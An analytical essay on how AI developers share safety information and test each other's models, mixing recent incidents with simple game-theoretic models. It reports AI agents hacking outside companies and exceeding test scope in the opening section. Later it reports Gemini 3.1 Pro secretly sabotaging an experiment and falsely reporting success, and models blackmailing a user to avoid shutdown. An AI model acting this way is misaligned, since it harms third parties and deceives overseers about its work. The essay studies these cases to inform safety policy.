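In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). CNN reported a hack by a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported hacks by Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

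Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

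These cases show similar failures at four developers, but they don't establish a common cause. Even the incidents involving Anthropic's models differ, since one resulted from deliberate access and the others from a mistake. Similar models, similar testing habits or a very large number of tests could each produce the same pattern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to a failure of operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation may not apply to the other companies. If it is right, better isolation would have contained the models without correcting their behaviour, so one incident can involve two separate safety problems.

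We can't tell from the incidents which developer is safest either, because nobody has published comparable figures for how many tests each company ran. Finding such incidents also takes a lot of work, so a developer that reports none may not have looked as hard. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident from January 2026. A second search, of about 481 million, found no further cases of similar severity.

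Still, slow transfer doesn't seem to have been the main problem in these incidents. All four companies had failures, so probably none of them had a reliable solution for secure testing that the others could have copied.

### When nobody is sure that a problem is solved

Using the grid requires being able to tell whether a cell is filled, which is often difficult even with a developer's help. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling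 out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

A model can meet a safety threshold because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. A rival that copied the safeguards but had a more capable model wouldn't get the same result, and Anthropic's next model might not either.

The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it judged the strength of the argument without testing the models. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

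Anthropic acknowledges much of this uncertainty. In its *Risk Report* (2026), it lists as limitations that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. The blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its automated filters that it had missed for eleven months. During those months, it would have counted a problem as covered that was at least partly uncovered.

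More access doesn't necessarily settle the matter. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for such automation since its previous risk report. METR says in the accompanying assessment of Anthropic's research that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

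Doubt about whether a solution works also discourages transfer. In the example with milder specialities, a developer values a rival's solution at 30, and adopting it would cost 20. If the developer thinks the solution has only a 60% chance of working in its own models, the expected value is 18, so it doesn't adopt the solution. It would do so only if it thought the chance was more than two thirds.

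## What sharing evaluation results does to effort

A developer that can't be sure whether a problem is solved has to act on its best guess, and a published test result may change that guess. Whether the developer then changes its work depends on what it and its rivals care about.

In Bindewald's theorem, news about rivals doesn't change how much effort a specialist makes, because each specialist already knows that nobody else will work on its problem. Tests of a specialist's own model still matter, because they show whether its solution works. News about rivals matters when several developers care about the same problem or need each other's help.

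### The belief at which a developer stops

Suppose a problem takes 1 unit of effort to solve and several developers each value a solution at 1.25 units. A developer that does the work gains 0.25 for certain. If it does nothing, it gains 1.25*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that a rival has already solved the problem. So it stops working on the problem once it thinks *p* is above 0.2.

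The general formula for this limit is 1 − (cost ÷ motivation). If the cost is 1, a developer with a motivation of 2 keeps going until it is 50% sure that a rival has succeeded, and one with a motivation of 10 until it is 90% sure. Weakly motivated developers therefore stop when they are less sure of a rival's success.

Now suppose a rival publishes a test result, and developers initially think there is a 10% chance that the rival has solved the problem. A model with a real solution passes the test 90% of the time, but a model without one also passes 30% of the time, because the test measures only part of the property. Out of 100 cases, the rival has a solution in 10 and passes in 9 of those. It has no solution in the other 90 but still passes in 27. A pass therefore raises the chance of a real solution from 10% to 25%, which is enough to make developers with a motivation of 1.25 stop, even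 though the problem is probably still unsolved.

Sharing a single result also means that if it is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake. If three other developers each run their own test, with independent errors, all three will mistake an unsolved problem for a solved one only 2.7% of the time. If they all rely on one published result, they will do so 30% of the time. Sharing is much safer when the developers have tested separately first. Pooling three independent results brings the figure back to 2.7%, because with these numbers the developers stop only if all three tests come out positive.

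The same test can also help. If developers start out 30% sure that a rival has solved the problem, none of them works on it. A failed test lowers that figure to about 6%, which gives each of them a reason to start. If the rival has succeeded, a passed test lets the others avoid duplicating the work.

In an assurance game, good news about rivals encourages effort instead of discouraging it. The four moderately concerned developers value each problem at 50 and would each have to contribute 25, so each contributes only if it is more than 50% sure that the other three will. A published result showing that the other three are making progress could therefore lead a developer to start work.

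When safety comes in degrees, errors in these beliefs do harm in proportion to their size. In the earlier example with an uncertain threshold, a keen developer adds enough effort to bring the total to 69 units. If the others have put in 40 but it believes they have put in 60, it adds 9 instead of 29. The total falls to 49, and the chance of success falls from 50% to 39%.

All of this holds only if developers can adopt each other's solutions. A convincing outside test might also make adoption easier by removing some of the doubt about whether a rival's method works.

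### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's half. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

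| What OpenAI tested | Claude models | OpenAI's reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Best results of any model | o3 slightly behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) | Weaker overall | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
| Avoiding made-up facts | Declined to answer up to 70% of the time, and often wrong when they did answer | Declined less often, but made up more |
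| Avoiding scheming | Sonnet 4 among the best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on | o3 among the best; o4-mini weak |

Neither company's models were ahead on every test, so each company could learn from the comparison, but the scores are only a rough guide. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had chosen because they worked on particular OpenAI models. This probably made Claude look better than it was, since it may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. In one jailbreaking test, Claude's apparent disadvantage disappeared once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. Testing an unfamiliar model can therefore also expose faults in the test.

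Anthropic's tests covered willingness to help with misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Some examined subjects OpenAI didn't prioritise, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse.

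OpenAI recommended giving Claude's high refusal rate specific attention. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found in OpenAI's models generally matched its existing research priorities. It promised more work on sycophancy and more published research on deception and power-seeking, all of which it was already working on. It also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it didn't attribute them to Anthropic's tests. It had launched GPT-5 in early August, before the two companies published their findings.

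So the exercise seems to have confirmed OpenAI's plans without redirecting them. This could be because OpenAI already knew its weaknesses, or because a company can describe almost any criticism as something it was already working on. The report doesn't contain enough detail about staff or budgets to tell which explanation is right.

### The deal that the two companies abandoned

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed on a contract for a second round of testing. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* broke the story in September 2026, and *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gave the terms. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its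 unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests three obstacles. Privileged access shows a rival where a model is weak. A rival could also train a cheaper model on the answers it collects, which is called distillation. And if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit.

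The first two obstacles would have been smaller under these terms, because the deal left out unreleased models and the companies promised not to keep data. The third is harder to avoid, since a useful test has to produce a record of what it found. A developer may then prefer not to learn about a gap that it would have fixed if it had found it alone. Ehsan concludes that such testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary. That seems too strong, given that the same two companies had done it voluntarily a year earlier.

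In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed that leading developers review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Reviews before release would reveal gaps earlier than the abandoned deal, which covered only models already on sale, but they would also expose more commercial secrets.

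### Tests that don't need a deal

Researchers can test a rival's released model without a formal exchange. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system plays out a simulated situation with the model under test. Anyone can run Petri, so another developer can repeat the tests on its own models.

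In one simulation, a model working as a research agent at an AI company is told to run an experiment that it objects to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced the data that the experiment depended on with zeros, reported a normal success, and disclosed the change only when the project leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change in 20 runs. The other ten models made none in 200 runs, although many openly interfered without permission.

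This is the kind of gap that a developer might miss in its own model. But Lynch and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking, because they developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might fail in a version that nobody has tried. The samples are also small, so even if the scenario were equally fair to all models, one that made no hidden changes in 20 runs could still make them in up to about 16% of runs, by the researchers' method of calculating uncertainty. A developer that took a clean result as proof that it had solved the problem would be making the mistake in the example above.

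Government institutes are another route for sharing results. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a committee of the US Congress that many developers have voluntary channels with the government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute that tests several companies' models could notice a problem that they all neglect. But because these channels are bilateral, each company sees only its own results unless the institute passes the information on.

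Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with private evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. OpenAI has said it will let outside groups assess models during training, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, it named no partner and set no terms of access. Testing during training would leave more time to fix a gap than testing just before release.

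### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main standing arrangement for sharing safety information between developers. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members at the time signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* records. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what the agreement covers:

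- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways to get past a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models acting autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving their defences, designing tests and doing safety research.

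The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow, arguing that a few well-defined subjects attract the teams who can act on the information, without giving them a lot of material they can't use. Of the four problems in the running example, resistance to misuse fits the agreement best. Honesty and understanding a model's internals don't clearly fit any of the three categories, so a developer might hear a lot about rivals' jailbreaks and nothing about their progress on honesty. The agreement mainly supports work in areas where the members already share a focus.

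The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the Forum's members had exchanged information that included collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The exchange is confidential. xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers are not members, and they are among the companies with the lowest grades for overall safety practice, so the information may not reach those who need it most. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members.

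The text of the agreement is private too. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* is a comment in an online discussion of why companies share too little safety research. It notes that outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement. It also makes a good case for private channels, since a company's lawyers and press office may let it show a rival a worrying result that they would never let it publish. But universities and smaller developers then can't use the result to find neglected problems.

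Competition law adds some uncertainty. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. But in June, Meserole had asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Those subjects overlap heavily with the Forum's list, so the bill wouldn't help honesty research much either.

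### When every developer takes the same test

Two years ago, the worry was that developers had too few tests in common. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate the leading models. Companies each reported results on their own narrow selection of benchmarks, which made the results hard to compare. Kaiyom and colleagues therefore tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks.

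Common tests make a company's claims easier to check, but they also reward work on some problems more than others. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a public ranking based on how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its list of risks has five areas, and the first version of the ranking covers parts of two of them, cybersecurity and harmful content. Artificial Analysis left deception, sycophancy, data protection and bias for later. It says it started with harms that almost everyone condemns because the right response to other requests is often a matter of judgement.

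In the running example, the ranking measures part of one problem, resistance to misuse, and none of the other three. Suppose four developers share rewards as in Kitcher's model, and each of the four problems has a reward of 2. If each developer works on a different problem, none wants to switch, because it would get only 1 by sharing. Now suppose a popular ranking raises the reward for work on misuse to 5. One developer leaves its own problem to share that reward and gets 2.5. The others stay, since splitting the reward three ways would give each only 1.67. Coverage falls from four problems to three, although the total reward for safety work has gone up.

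Some of this convergence is useful, because every developer's model needs to resist misuse and a ranking pressures the lowest-ranked companies to improve. But it does harm when developers move people away from inventing solutions to problems that nobody measures.

Developers may also raise a score without solving the problem behind it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Several rankings that cover different problems would make this harder. For example, Kaiyom and colleagues chose benchmarks that covered deception and discrimination, which the newer ranking leaves out.

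There is no clear public evidence that any developer has shifted safety effort from one problem to another because of a published comparison. The Forum reports that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it doesn't say what they were or whether members would have made them anyway. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on a test in which models from several developers blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, but it had published that comparison itself, so it didn't need a rival to point out the problem. The new ranking is only a few days old, too recent to have had much effect.

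The laboratory evidence doesn't settle the question either. People in Takeuchi and Seki's experiment redirected their contributions in response to information, but a public comparison can redirect developers only towards the problems it includes.

### Pledges and agreed divisions of work

Information helps more when developers can make commitments that depend on it. In the worse version of the earlier race between two specialists, both skipped their safety work, although both would have gained if they had both done it.

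Suppose each developer can instead sign a pledge to do its safety work only if the other signs too. Signing carries no risk as long as both keep their word. If the other refuses, neither does the work, and the signer is no worse off than before. If the other signs, both gain 100.

A developer might still sign the pledge and then cheat. Suppose its rival might discover this early enough to stop its own safety work, leaving both with nothing. Cheating is worth 120 if it goes unnoticed, compared with 100 for keeping the pledge, so the developer gains on average by cheating only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. Mutual testing wouldn't have to be very reliable to deter cheating in this example, but it would have to measure whether the work had been done.

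Recent proposals to slow AI development are conditional in this way. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that development needed to slow down. Any of them could have slowed down alone, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the proposals depend on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could check whether companies keep their pledges, but it would be checking the companies that set it up.

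An "I will if you will" pledge is less useful in a volunteer's dilemma, where it would only make two developers do the same work. They need to divide the problems. Suppose two developers each value solving honesty at 1.25 and solving resistance to misuse at 1.25, and solving either one takes effort worth 1. If they choose independently, as in the mixed equilibrium, they solve each problem 36% of the time and both problems only 13% of the time. If one agrees to take honesty and the other misuse, they solve both, and each gains 1.5 instead of an average of 0.5.

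Nobody has to enforce this agreement. A developer that broke it would save 1 in effort but lose a solution worth 1.25, because its rival would be working on the other problem. If the motivation for each problem were 0.75, the agreement would still be worth 0.5 to each developer, but breaking it would save 1 and lose only 0.75. The developers would then need a contract or some other penalty for leaving the work undone.

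The 2026 proposals cover how fast developers should build models, how to test them and what to tell each other. Dividing up research would go further and might raise harder questions under competition law, because rivals would be agreeing on what each would develop. The Banks–Schiff bill would reportedly protect information sharing, but that protection may not extend to such an agreement.
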